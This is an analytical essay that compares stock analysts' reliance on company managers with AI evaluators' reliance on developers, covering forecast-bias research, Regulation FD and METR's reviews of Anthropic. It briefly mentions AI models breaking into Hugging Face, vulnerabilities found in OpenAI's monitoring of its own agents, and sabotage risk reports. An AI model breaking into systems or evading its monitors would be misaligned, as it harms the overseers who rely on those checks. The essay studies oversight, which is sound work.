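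| Lower pay | 1% | 3% | 69% |
| Lower chance of promotion | 2% | 1% | 73% |

About a quarter of analysts thought an unusually negative recommendation was very likely to lose them access, while slightly more thought it would improve their standing with clients. Hardly any expected their employer to punish them directly.

Analysts seemed more worried in the interviews. One said that immediately after a downgrade, a company cancelled a series of investor meetings the analyst had arranged. Another said that a company with a sell rating would not attend the brokerage's conference or spend three days meeting its clients. A third said that "most of the sell-side is worried more about what management thinks of them" than about doing a good job for investors. Several thought that inexperienced analysts were the most vulnerable because they were less able to produce their own research. This fits Mayew's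 finding that prestige protected analysts after a downgrade.

Only 11% of the analysts who received the survey answered it, and all of them had recently published research. Analysts who had already left the profession after losing access could not answer, but those with a grievance against company managers may have been especially keen to. The percentages are best read as a sign that many analysts took the threat seriously.

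### How a biased forecast can be more accurate

*Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (Lim, 2001) showed how a slanted forecast can be more accurate than an unbiased one. In Lim's model, analysts try to minimize their expected squared error. A little optimism improves their access to management, and the information they get makes their forecasts more precise. The forecast with the smallest expected error is therefore too optimistic on average.

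An invented example shows how the trade-off works. Suppose an analyst forecasts a company's earnings in cents per share, and adds a deliberate bias of *b* cents, where *b* is between 0 and 1. The expected squared error has two parts:

- **Squared bias**, *b*², which is the cost of being too high on average.
- **Error variance**, which measures how widely the forecasts scatter around that average. Assume it equals 4 − 2*b*, because managers tell a friendlier analyst more.

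The total is *b*² + 4 − 2*b*, which is the same as (*b* − 1)² + 3. It is lowest when *b* = 1.

| Bias, *b* | Squared bias | Error variance | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An honest analyst with no access has an expected squared error of 4, compared with 3 for the friendly analyst. The numbers are arbitrary, but the reasoning applies more generally. A small bias adds very little squared error, since the square of a small number is tiny. If even a small bias gains the analyst a noticeable amount of information, some bias will reduce the total error.

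A dependent examiner's report can therefore be biased and still be more accurate than an uninformed examiner's. If investors in this example ignored every analyst who was friendly with management, they would get worse forecasts. They would do best to subtract the bias from the friendly analyst's forecast, which would reduce the squared error to 2. To do that, they need to know the size of the bias, which they can estimate from years of forecasts and published earnings. Readers of AI evaluations have no such record.

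Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure for some readers. Suppose errors in the example follow a normal distribution, and an investor gets into trouble if a forecast is more than 2 cents too high. This happens about 16% of the time with the honest forecast and 24% of the time with the friendly one, even though the friendly forecast is more accurate on average. Overestimates of more than about 3.4 cents are more common with the honest forecast, because its errors are more spread out. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false reassurance could still reasonably prefer the honest but less informed analyst.

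Lim found that the bias in individual analysts' forecasts varied with the characteristics of the analyst and the company as the model predicted. Other researchers tested a related prediction, that analysts should be more optimistic about companies whose earnings are hard to predict, because private information is worth more there. *The Problems with Analysts* (Choi, 2007) reports that Das, Levine and Sivaramakrishnan found this in forecasts from 1989 to 1993 by Value Line, an independent research firm. But Eames and Glover, in *Earnings Predictability And Broker-Analysts' Earnings Forecast Bias*, found that in forecasts made shortly before companies announced their earnings, analysts were more pessimistic about companies with unpredictable earnings, across several periods and measures.

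### Forecasts that companies can beat

These results are easier to reconcile if managers want different things at different times. Early in the year, a high forecast supports the share price. Just before the results come out, managers prefer a low forecast, because investors tend to reward companies that beat forecasts. Managers often sell their own shares soon after an earnings announcement, so they may benefit personally from both the high forecast and the later low one.

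Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts’ Access to Management*, tested this idea with forecasts from January 1983 to June 2000. They compared each analyst's first and last forecasts for the same period with the earnings the company later reported, and sorted analysts into four groups: too high then too low, too high both times, too low both times, and too low then too high.

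Analysts whose forecasts started high and finished low were more accurate than the other groups, when each analyst was compared with others who followed the same company. They were also less likely to lose their jobs, even after Ke and Yu allowed for their current accuracy. About 15% of analysts in the annual sample disappeared from the forecasting database the following year, which Ke and Yu treated as a sign that their employers had fired them. Analysts whose forecasts were high both times were the least accurate, so constant optimism did not seem to get them useful information.

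The advantages of starting with a high forecast and finishing with a low one were greatest at companies where insiders were selling many shares or where earnings were hard to predict. Both findings support the access explanation, because managers have most to gain from a helpful forecast when insiders are selling, and analysts have most to gain from private information when earnings are hard to predict.

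Ke and Yu counted a final forecast as "low" if it was below the reported earnings or exactly right. Including the exact forecasts makes that group look more accurate, which could have exaggerated the result. But the same definition applied to analysts who were low both times, and their annual forecasts were no more accurate than those of analysts who went from low to high. The exact forecasts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

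An analyst needs good information to make a forecast that a company will narrowly beat. If the forecast is far too low, the analyst looks incompetent, and if it is slightly too high, the company misses it. Bissessur and Veenman tested this in *Analyst Information Precision and Small Earnings Surprises*, using quarterly results from 1993 to 2013. They expected companies to narrowly beat forecasts less often when analysts were more uncertain about earnings. They concluded that analysts still had important incentives to please managers after the 2000 rule.

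Analysts can also keep a forecast low by leaving out good news. *Stock analysts accentuate the negative so firms can achieve more positives* (Finder, 2019) describes a study by Berger, Ham and Kaplan of 8,860 analysts and 7,933 companies over 71 quarters. Analysts lowered their forecasts for the current quarter 19.5% of the time and raised them 13% of the time. But they raised their share-price targets and their forecasts for later periods 11.2% of the time and lowered them 9.3% of the time.

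These other revisions also predicted errors in the same analysts' forecasts for the current quarter, especially when the news was good. The analysts seem to have known that earnings would be higher than they forecast, but put that information elsewhere in the full research report, where clients could find it. People who saw only the headline forecast in a commercial database would have missed it.

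### Silence instead of bad news

Analysts may be able to avoid offending a company without writing anything misleading. They can choose to cover companies they like, and either delay bad news about the others or stop covering them.

Negative recommendations were rare. According to Choi, 5.7% of the recommendations in one large American database from 1985 to 1996 were to sell, while 47.1% were to buy. Among the analysts whom professional investors voted the best in the country, 0.5% of recommendations from 1997 to 1999 were to sell.

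McNichols and O'Brien (1997) asked whether analysts were exaggerating or choosing to cover companies they liked. They used recommendations by 523 analysts from July 1987 to December 1994 to compare companies that analysts had just started to cover with companies they already covered. If analysts exaggerated about every company, the two groups should have received similar ratings. The newly covered companies received better ratings, as expected if analysts chose companies they liked, since they would have had less time to become disappointed with them.

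Published recommendations, taken together, could thus be too favourable even if every analyst believed what they wrote, because the analysts with the most negative opinions had not published them. Choi notes that investors would also have less information about companies with poor prospects, which is where a warning would help most.

Analysts' choice of companies did not explain everything in the data. Analysts also took longer to downgrade a company than to upgrade one. They may have delayed downgrades to protect their access, or they may have been slow to accept that they had been wrong. They did not avoid negative ratings altogether, since 30.4% of the 3,774 companies received a sell rating at least once.

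Analysts seem reluctant to stop covering a company, even when they see signs that its managers are deliberately misrepresenting the accounts. When Brown and colleagues asked analysts what they would do in that situation, only 13% said they were extremely likely to drop the company, while 53% said they were extremely likely to lower their recommendation. The most common response, at 81%, was to ask management for more information, which shows how much analysts depend on managers even when they have reason to distrust them. Analysts may act less boldly in practice than they said they would in the survey.

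### Franker advice in private

Some analysts appear to give their better-informed opinions to a smaller audience. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2022) studied this in China, using confidential votes in which fund managers chose the best analysts. Analysts value the votes because winners can expect higher bonuses and better chances of promotion.

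For each pair of fund manager and analyst, the researchers calculated how many of the shares the manager sold were ones the analyst was publicly recommending. The higher this measure was, the more likely the manager was to vote for the analyst. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile went with a 10% rise, relative to the average, in the chance that the manager would name the analyst as first choice. If managers knew only the analyst's public opinion, those sales would suggest that they disagreed with it, and they should have been less likely to vote for the analyst.

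Other investors did worse as a result. Shares that the analysts publicly recommended but the fund managers who voted for them sold rose by about 1.24% more than expected over the three days around the recommendation, then lost most of that gain over the next 40 trading days. Over those 40 days, people who bought after every positive recommendation earned about 1.5% less than fund managers who followed only the recommendations that came with a private "buy".

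The researchers could not observe the private advice, so they inferred it from trades and votes. But American investigators found written evidence in one famous case. Around 2000, Henry Blodget, an internet analyst at Merrill Lynch, recommended technology shares to the public while calling some of them "dogs" in private emails. Blodget later settled with the regulator without admitting or denying fraud.

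Hirshleifer and colleagues think analysts in China made their public recommendations less accurate to keep their private advice valuable to fund managers. They ruled out access to company managers as an explanation for their measure, so their study isn't evidence that companies punished honest analysts. The analysts Berger, Ham and Kaplan studied seem to have moved good news out of their headline forecasts partly to please company managers. In both cases, paying clients learned more than the public did. In AI evaluation, the fuller private report may go to the company being evaluated, as it did when METR wrote separate reports for four developers in 2026.

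### Other explanations for the optimism

If analysts cover companies they like, they will look biased even without pressure from managers. But this cannot easily explain why the accuracy gap after upgrades and downgrades disappeared once the disclosure rule took effect, since analysts could still choose companies they liked. It also does not explain why managers took fewer questions from less prestigious analysts after a downgrade.

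Francis and Philbrick found a way to separate the two explanations by studying Value Line, where one group set the firm's ratings and a different group of analysts forecast earnings. The forecasters could not choose a better rating to please a company, but they could give it a flattering forecast. Choi reports that their forecasts from 1987 to 1989 were too high by an average of 23 cents per share for companies with sell ratings and 19 cents for those with hold ratings. The forecasters may have been trying to make up for the bad rating. However, the difference was only marginally significant, and companies with bad ratings may have had more disappointing results than anyone expected.

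*Are Analysts' Loss Functions Asymmetric?* discusses a purely statistical explanation for optimistic forecasts, which is that company earnings are skewed. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of earning 10 cents per share and a 10% chance of losing 20 cents. The average outcome is 7 cents, but an analyst who wants the smallest average absolute error should still forecast 10 cents, because that will be exactly right nine times out of ten. Over many years this analyst will look 3 cents too optimistic on average without trying to please anyone. This may account for part of the general optimism in forecasts, but it doesn't obviously explain why analysts start with high forecasts and finish with low ones, or why those who do so keep their jobs more often.

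Analysts may also be optimistic by temperament, or become attached to companies they have studied for years. There is little direct evidence on this. Hong and Kubik mention a survey of about 30 investment professionals, who thought conflicts of interest explained analysts' optimism better than errors of judgement or the choice of companies did. The survey is too small to settle the question, but the respondents had seen analysts at work.

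Analysts may also have been trying to please their own employers, who wanted banking business from the same companies. To check this, Ke and Yu looked separately at brokerages with no investment bank. Analysts there whose forecasts started high and finished low were also more accurate and less likely to lose their jobs, so banking cannot explain the whole pattern. Ke and Yu could not rule out that banking explained part of the pattern at the investment banks.

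## Has dependence on developers softened evaluators' findings?

METR says its need for good relations with developers has affected how it works. In a May 2026 report on four developers, it left out some unflattering claims and avoided comparing the companies. But it has severely criticised Anthropic's safety arguments, and Anthropic gave it more access a few months later. None of this shows that METR changed a conclusion about risk to please a developer, but there have been too few evaluations to rule that out.

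### What METR left out of its report on four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on some of its earlier agreements. But METR explained in a footnote how its relationships with the companies had influenced the project.

METR let the companies withdraw without public disclosure at any time before they approved the use of their non-public information. A company that disliked the private report METR wrote for it could therefore have withdrawn without readers ever knowing it had taken part. Four companies are named, but readers cannot tell whether another one left. Investors have a similar problem when analysts stop covering a company instead of criticising it.

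The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction, partly to maintain good relationships.

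In some cases METR decided against making an unflattering claim. One reader, commenting on the online summary, inferred that METR wanted to preserve its relationships, but METR said the claims were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful author leaves out weak and marginal claims, but it is unclear whether METR would have been as strict with flattering ones. If it demanded stronger evidence for criticism than for praise, the report could contain only true statements and still be too favourable.

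METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. Readers may lose more from this omission than from any other. METR had examined four rival developers over the same month, so it was in an unusually good position to tell governments and customers which of them was managing its agents best. However, a company that expected to come last in a comparison would have had good reason to withdraw silently, so METR might have compared only the better ones.

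The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. METR's openness makes it hard to compare with other evaluators, because one that made the same compromises without disclosing them would look more independent.

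### The assessment of Anthropic's research speed

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which took a small team eleven weeks, examined a single company in much more depth. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

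The estimate relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and after October 2025, and the answer depended a good deal on the method:

| Method | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
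| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Results this spread out leave an evaluator a lot of room for judgement, and pressure from a developer could influence that judgement without anyone misstating a number. METR's team was not unanimous on the final estimate, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

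METR used its access to challenge a public claim by Anthropic. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August described the speed-up from AI as large but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could not have made this criticism without the private version, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish it.

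The redactions were a much bigger problem, because they covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on X that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. Anthropic's official reason was also that the evidence could help competitors. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

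Anthropic's reason is plausible because competitors would want evidence about what makes AI research faster, and people who worry about the pace of AI development might not want it to spread. But the same reason could justify removing almost any evidence on the subject, including evidence that embarrassed Anthropic, and readers cannot tell whether that happened.

Readers cannot assume that the evidence redacted from METR's report supports a single conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case for rapid acceleration than it could publish. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have appeared otherwise. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

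Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Brinsa adds that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected but could decline individual requests, and that METR never asked to try the unreleased models itself. METR may have thought that records and interviews would answer its question better. But an evaluator that wants to stay on good terms with a developer may avoid requests it expects the developer to refuse, and outsiders would then see no refusal.

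It isn't even clear that Anthropic would have preferred a lower estimate. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and investors might be pleased to hear that the company's models were improving twice as fast. The finding also supported the argument for slowing AI development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made in September. The assessment is therefore a poor test of whether METR will publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes.

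### METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's May 2026 review is a better test. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR responded that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR mainly criticized a survey in which Anthropic had asked its staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants, questions that were too coarse, and a framing that could affect the answers. It had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

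METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

METR also published two versions of this review. The first covered the report as Anthropic originally wrote it, and the second covered changes METR expected Anthropic to make. For the second, METR used non-public material, including Anthropic's internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. METR recommended that people read the first version. If METR had published only the second, Anthropic could have corrected its mistakes before the public learned about them.

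METR had judged Anthropic's earlier reports more favourably. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage, and METR agreed with that conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and thought that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. The severe review came two months later, so METR's reviews did not simply become more favourable as the two organisations worked together more.

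The November 2026 review was critical in a different way. It accepted that the risk was low but not that Anthropic's July models were clearly below the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that Anthropic's models seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's official wording may have been more cautious than some of its staff would have liked. But the review was about the July models, while Cotra was commenting on the assessment of Anthropic in October, so the two statements may not conflict.

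In October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, even where it criticised the argument. The risk may have been low, or METR may have found it easier to criticise Anthropic's methods than to reject its conclusion, which would be much more damaging to the company. We can't tell from the reviews alone which explanation is correct.

### Did criticism cost METR its access?

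Anthropic kept working with METR after the May review. It let METR's staff begin their eleven-week assessment in August and gave METR employee-like access in October. METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. The November review came after all of this, so only METR's future access can show how Anthropic responded to that review.

OpenAI also kept working with METR after a critical report. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities during a three-week attack on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The following month, OpenAI announced that METR would examine its largest reinforcement learning run. METR's list of updates records no case of a developer withdrawing its access after a bad finding.

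But Anthropic and OpenAI had other reasons to expand access. Both had promised closer outside scrutiny in September, when the public was alarmed about AI incidents, and expelling the best-known evaluator would have looked very bad. METR's prestige may protect it, as it did the stock analysts whom managers kept calling on after a downgrade. A new evaluator with no reputation might be more likely to lose access after criticizing a developer.

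Retaliation could also be too subtle to appear in a list of published work. A developer could answer an evaluator's questions more slowly, offer less time for testing, or choose another evaluator for the next model. None of these would prove retaliation, because busy staff or changed release dates could also explain them.

Short testing times can make findings too reassuring even when nobody is retaliating. In April 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 before release. A rushed test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to find one that doesn't exist, so an evaluator can report everything it found and still underestimate the danger.

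Developers' employees may also risk their jobs by sharing information with evaluators. TechCrunch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers denied the accusation. The dismissals do not show that OpenAI punished METR, since OpenAI gave METR more work in November, and a company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to an evaluator, especially if they are unsure which information the evaluator is allowed to have. That would make evaluators' findings less complete, and quite possibly more favourable to developers.

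### Too close to the developers?

Gyges denied that METR could be a meaningful check on Anthropic, in part by rejecting Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges argues that bank supervisors have legal backing, while METR's staff would know that Anthropic could remove them if they didn't "play nice".

The argument about staffing is that even a completely independent METR would be too small to keep track of what Anthropic was doing. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, and Gyges believes that only a small fraction of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands of people. This is a good reason not to treat METR as a general inspector of the company, but size matters less when METR asks a narrow question. For example, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and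 found several.

Gyges also thinks METR's refusal of developers' money means less than it appears to, because METR accepts free tokens. Tokens are the main product developers sell, and Gyges thinks the ones METR receives are worth millions of dollars. METR could not properly resell them, and Gyges doesn't suggest that it would.

The remaining financial argument concerns Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. According to Gyges, its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre from which METR was later spun out. Gyges writes that METR seems to have mostly cut this tie, but that it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had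 funded.

Gyges suspects that the donors always intended the $10 million for METR, but admits having no proof. If the grant is part of the roughly $71 million that METR raised in the six months to August 2026, it is about a seventh of the total, so its loss would hurt METR but probably not force it to close. The personal connections are harder to dismiss, because no rule about payment would remove them.

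Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, describes similar concerns about METR's investigation of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined only after the investigation ended. That answers the concern that he was already helping to govern the foundation during the investigation, but leaves open whether he and OpenAI were discussing the position at the time, which an auditor's conflict rules would normally cover.

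Curi also notes that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials defend such moves by saying that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is true and explains why conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, but it does not show that they are harmless. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results.

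METR has been more modest about its role than some of its critics suggest. After its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, it told people not to regard either model as "audited" and said it had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight. Gyges objects partly to Amodei, for presenting METR as something closer to a regulator, and partly to METR, for not correcting him.

### Or too hostile to them?

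Other critics suspect evaluators of exaggerating the danger. Curi reports that some people have singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity, and an evaluator who already believes this might interpret ambiguous evidence as alarming.

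Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes the charge more aggressively. The campaign group compares AI safety organisations with the researchers who studied online disinformation, whom it regards as partisan censors. It complains that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR collaborates with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the American government. A person's views on immigration reveal very little about whether they can measure an AI model's abilities. The group argues more reasonably that evaluators who want regulation may gain influence and funding if the public becomes more frightened.

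Some evidence counts against this picture of METR. METR agreed three times that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, which an organisation determined to raise the alarm would be unlikely to do. According to Mowshowitz, its team also had not expected to find the substantial acceleration in Anthropic's research that it estimated in November.

Being accused of both faults doesn't prove that METR is neutral, because an evaluator can have both. It might soften its criticism of one company's conduct to protect its access, while overstating the general danger from AI because its staff sincerely believe in it. These biases would not cancel out, because they would affect different statements. The *Frontier Risk Report*, for instance, could in principle overstate the danger from AI agents and still criticize the four companies that ran them too mildly.

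### What would show softening

AI evaluation has nothing like the record of forecasts and later earnings that exposed bias among stock analysts. Comparable evidence would have to come from several places:

| Evidence | What would suggest softening | Why it is hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| Two evaluators with equal access to the same model, only one of which needs to be invited back | The dependent evaluator is consistently more favourable | Almost every evaluator with deep access relies on the developer for it |
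| Private drafts alongside the published reports | Criticism disappears or becomes milder | The drafts contain confidential information |
| Reports before and after developers lose a right to approve them | Findings become harsher after the change | The models and the tests change at the same time |
| Later incidents and discoveries | Evaluators underestimate risks more often than they overestimate them | Catastrophes are rare, and developers may fix a problem before it causes harm |
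| Requests for access and the developer's answers | Refusals increase after critical findings | Evaluators rarely publish them |

Comparing dependent and independent evaluators is especially difficult. Someone who tests only the public version of a model may be harsher than METR because they are freer to criticise the developer, or because they don't know about safeguards that METR has seen. As with stock analysts, the more favourable evaluator could be slightly biased and still be more accurate.

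The small number of evaluations also makes any softening hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that an impartial evaluator would agree with 80% of developers' claims that a risk is low, while an evaluator worried about losing access would agree with 95%. The impartial evaluator would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of agreeing five times in a row, and the worried one about a 77% chance (0.95⁵). After five agreements, someone who initially thought the evaluator was equally likely to be either kind would be only about 70% sure that it was the worried kind. Researchers would need about 75 reviews from each kind of evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

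METR's list contains five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, from October 2025 to November 2026. They provide less evidence than five unrelated reviews would, because one organisation wrote them all about one company, and two of them examined different sections of the same report. Adding other evaluators would help only a little, since each has its own methods and negotiates its own terms with a few developers.

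The example also assumes that we know how often an impartial evaluator would agree. Nobody does, partly because the tests are unreliable. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Until the tests improve, a reassuring result could come from a safe model, a weak test or an evaluator's wish to keep its access.

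Some of the missing evidence already exists in private. METR wrote a separate report for each company in its four-developer project, and comparing those with the public report would show what the public one left out and whether the omissions favoured the companies. An independent reader could make the comparison under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusion. Transluce has promised to report what it requested from OpenAI and what OpenAI refused, and similar disclosures from other evaluators would provide more of the missing evidence.

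## Did equal-disclosure rules end analysts' dependence on access?

One way to stop companies from rewarding friendly analysts with private information is to make companies share it with everyone at the same time. The United States adopted such a rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, in 2000. Analysts' reports moved share prices less afterwards, which suggests that companies were passing on fewer private tips. But companies could still meet whichever analysts they liked, and those meetings still seem to help the analysts who get them. A different version of the rule took effect for credit rating agencies in 2010. It gave rival agencies the same data as the agency the issuer had hired, but few of the rivals appear to have used it.

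### What the rule requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, described two main concerns in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000). Many companies were warning analysts or large investors about their earnings before telling the public, so a few people could trade at everyone else's expense. The SEC also feared that managers would give information to particular analysts to win their goodwill, and that analysts might slant their reports to keep receiving it. It had also seen accounts of companies excluding critical analysts from calls and meetings.

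Nearly 6,000 people and organisations sent comments on the proposal. Most were individual investors, who supported it almost unanimously. Some companies and securities firms warned that managers who feared breaking the rule would stop talking to outsiders altogether. In response, the SEC made clear that investors could not sue over a breach of the rule alone. It also made clear that it would penalise companies only if they knew, or recklessly failed to realise, that they were giving away important information.

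The rule took effect on 23 October 2000. A company that gives analysts or investors "material" information must also publish it, and must do so at the same time if the disclosure is intentional. After an accidental disclosure, the company has 24 hours from when a senior official finds out, or until the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later. It can publish through an official filing, a press release or a call that anyone can listen to.

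Information is material if it would very probably matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding whether to buy or sell. The SEC refused to list everything that counts as material, but told companies to be careful with earnings, mergers, new products, changes of management or auditor, and bankruptcy. It was strictest about earnings. A manager who privately tells an analyst, or even hints, that earnings will match analysts' forecasts has probably broken the rule. Companies can't avoid the rule by splitting a material fact into pieces that look trivial.

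Equal-disclosure rules still let managers share minor details with an analyst, even if the analyst can combine them with other knowledge to reach an important conclusion. The SEC calls the result a "mosaic". For example, a manager might mention that one factory has started a night shift. This would mean little to most shareholders, but an analyst who already knows what the factory makes and who buys it might raise a sales forecast.

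The rule does not cover everyone outside the company:

| Recipient | Can the company tell them material news before the public? |
|---|---|
| Brokerages and their analysts | No |
| Investment advisers, fund managers and hedge funds | No |
| Shareholders who are likely to trade on the news | No |
| The company's own lawyers, bankers and accountants | Yes, because they owe it a duty of trust |
| Anyone who expressly agrees to keep the news confidential | Yes |
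| Credit rating agencies that publish their ratings | Yes under the original rule, but regulators later removed this exemption |
| Journalists, customers, suppliers and government agencies | Yes, in the ordinary course of business |

The exception for people who promise confidentiality is of little use to stock analysts, because they could not put the information in reports for clients. AI evaluators usually make such promises and then negotiate over what they may publish.

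The rule also leaves companies free to choose whom they meet and whose questions they answer. They could therefore still exclude critics, though the critics would miss less than before.

### What happened to analysts' reports

In *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, Gintschel and Markov (2002) measured how far share prices moved when analysts issued forecasts and recommendations, from a year before the rule to a year after it. Investors should react less to an analyst who has stopped getting tips from managers. The average price movement fell by 32% according to an early draft, and by 28% according to the published version (2005). After a 28% fall, a report that would once have moved a share price by 2.5% would move it by 1.8%.

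A lot else changed in those two years. The boom in internet shares ended in 2000, the American economy went into recession in 2001, and stock exchanges switched from pricing shares in fractions to decimals. Investors may have lost faith in analysts who had recommended internet companies that later collapsed. Gintschel and Markov's best evidence against this is that the fall varied with features of the brokerage and the share that they linked to the amount of private disclosure before the rule. This makes the rule a more likely cause, although the brokerages with the best access may also have suffered the most damage to their reputations in the crash.

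A smaller price movement isn't necessarily good for investors. If companies now publish what they used to tell analysts, investors lose nothing when an analyst's report contains less news. But if companies have stopped disclosing it altogether, everyone knows less. Analysts' forecasts should help show which happened, because they ought to get worse if companies are disclosing less.

Researchers disagree about whether equal-disclosure rules ended analysts' dependence on access. In *Who Is Afraid of Reg FD?*, Agrawal, Chadha and Chen (2006) examined quarterly forecasts from almost ten years around the rule's adoption and found that both individual and consensus forecasts became less accurate, particularly for smaller companies and for forecasts made early. Analysts also disagreed with each other more, and increasingly so over time. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that forecasts had become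 worse because companies were giving less private guidance.

Kellogg Insight's *Savvy Financial Analysts Have Adapted to Regulation Fair Disclosure* describes research by Partha Mohanram and Shyam Sunder that found no loss of accuracy. Their 2006 paper, *How has regulation FD affected the operations of financial analysts?*, found that analysts were putting more effort into finding their own information. To make time for this, they seem to have dropped some of the companies that many other analysts already followed. If so, analysts were doing more of their own research and repeating less of what managers told them, a benefit of the rule that accuracy figures alone would not show.

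The two findings may be compatible. An early comparison published by NYU Stern found that after the rule, analysts were less likely to forecast earnings exactly right and their forecasts were more spread out, but the median error hardly changed. Most forecasts could have been about as good as before while a minority got worse, which would fit Agrawal and colleagues' finding that small companies and early forecasts were the most affected. The ten years they studied also included the accounting reforms that followed Enron's collapse and new restrictions on analysts at investment banks, so the growing disagreement among analysts may have had several causes.

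Which analysts lost accuracy matters more to the question of dependence than whether the average fell. Findlay and Mathew (2006), in *An Examination of the Differential Impact of Regulation FD on Analysts' Forecast*, found that accuracy declined overall, but that the least accurate analysts improved while the most accurate got worse. This would happen to some extent without any rule, because some of the best analysts in any period are lucky and their luck doesn't last. Luck is a less likely explanation for their other finding, that the size of an analyst's brokerage and the analyst's experience with a company helped to predict who would be more accurate than their rivals before the rule, but not afterwards. Large brokerages and long relationships had presumably brought private guidance, which became much scarcer after the rule. Chen and Matsumoto similarly found that the accuracy gap between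 favourable and unfavourable analysts disappeared after the rule, so an analyst who downgraded a company after 2000 probably had less information to lose.

### A court case that weakened the rule

A second test came in 2005, well after the crash in internet shares. A senior manager at the software company Siebel Systems had been optimistic in private meetings with investors while the company's public statements were gloomy. The SEC sued and lost. It was the first case under the rule to reach a court.

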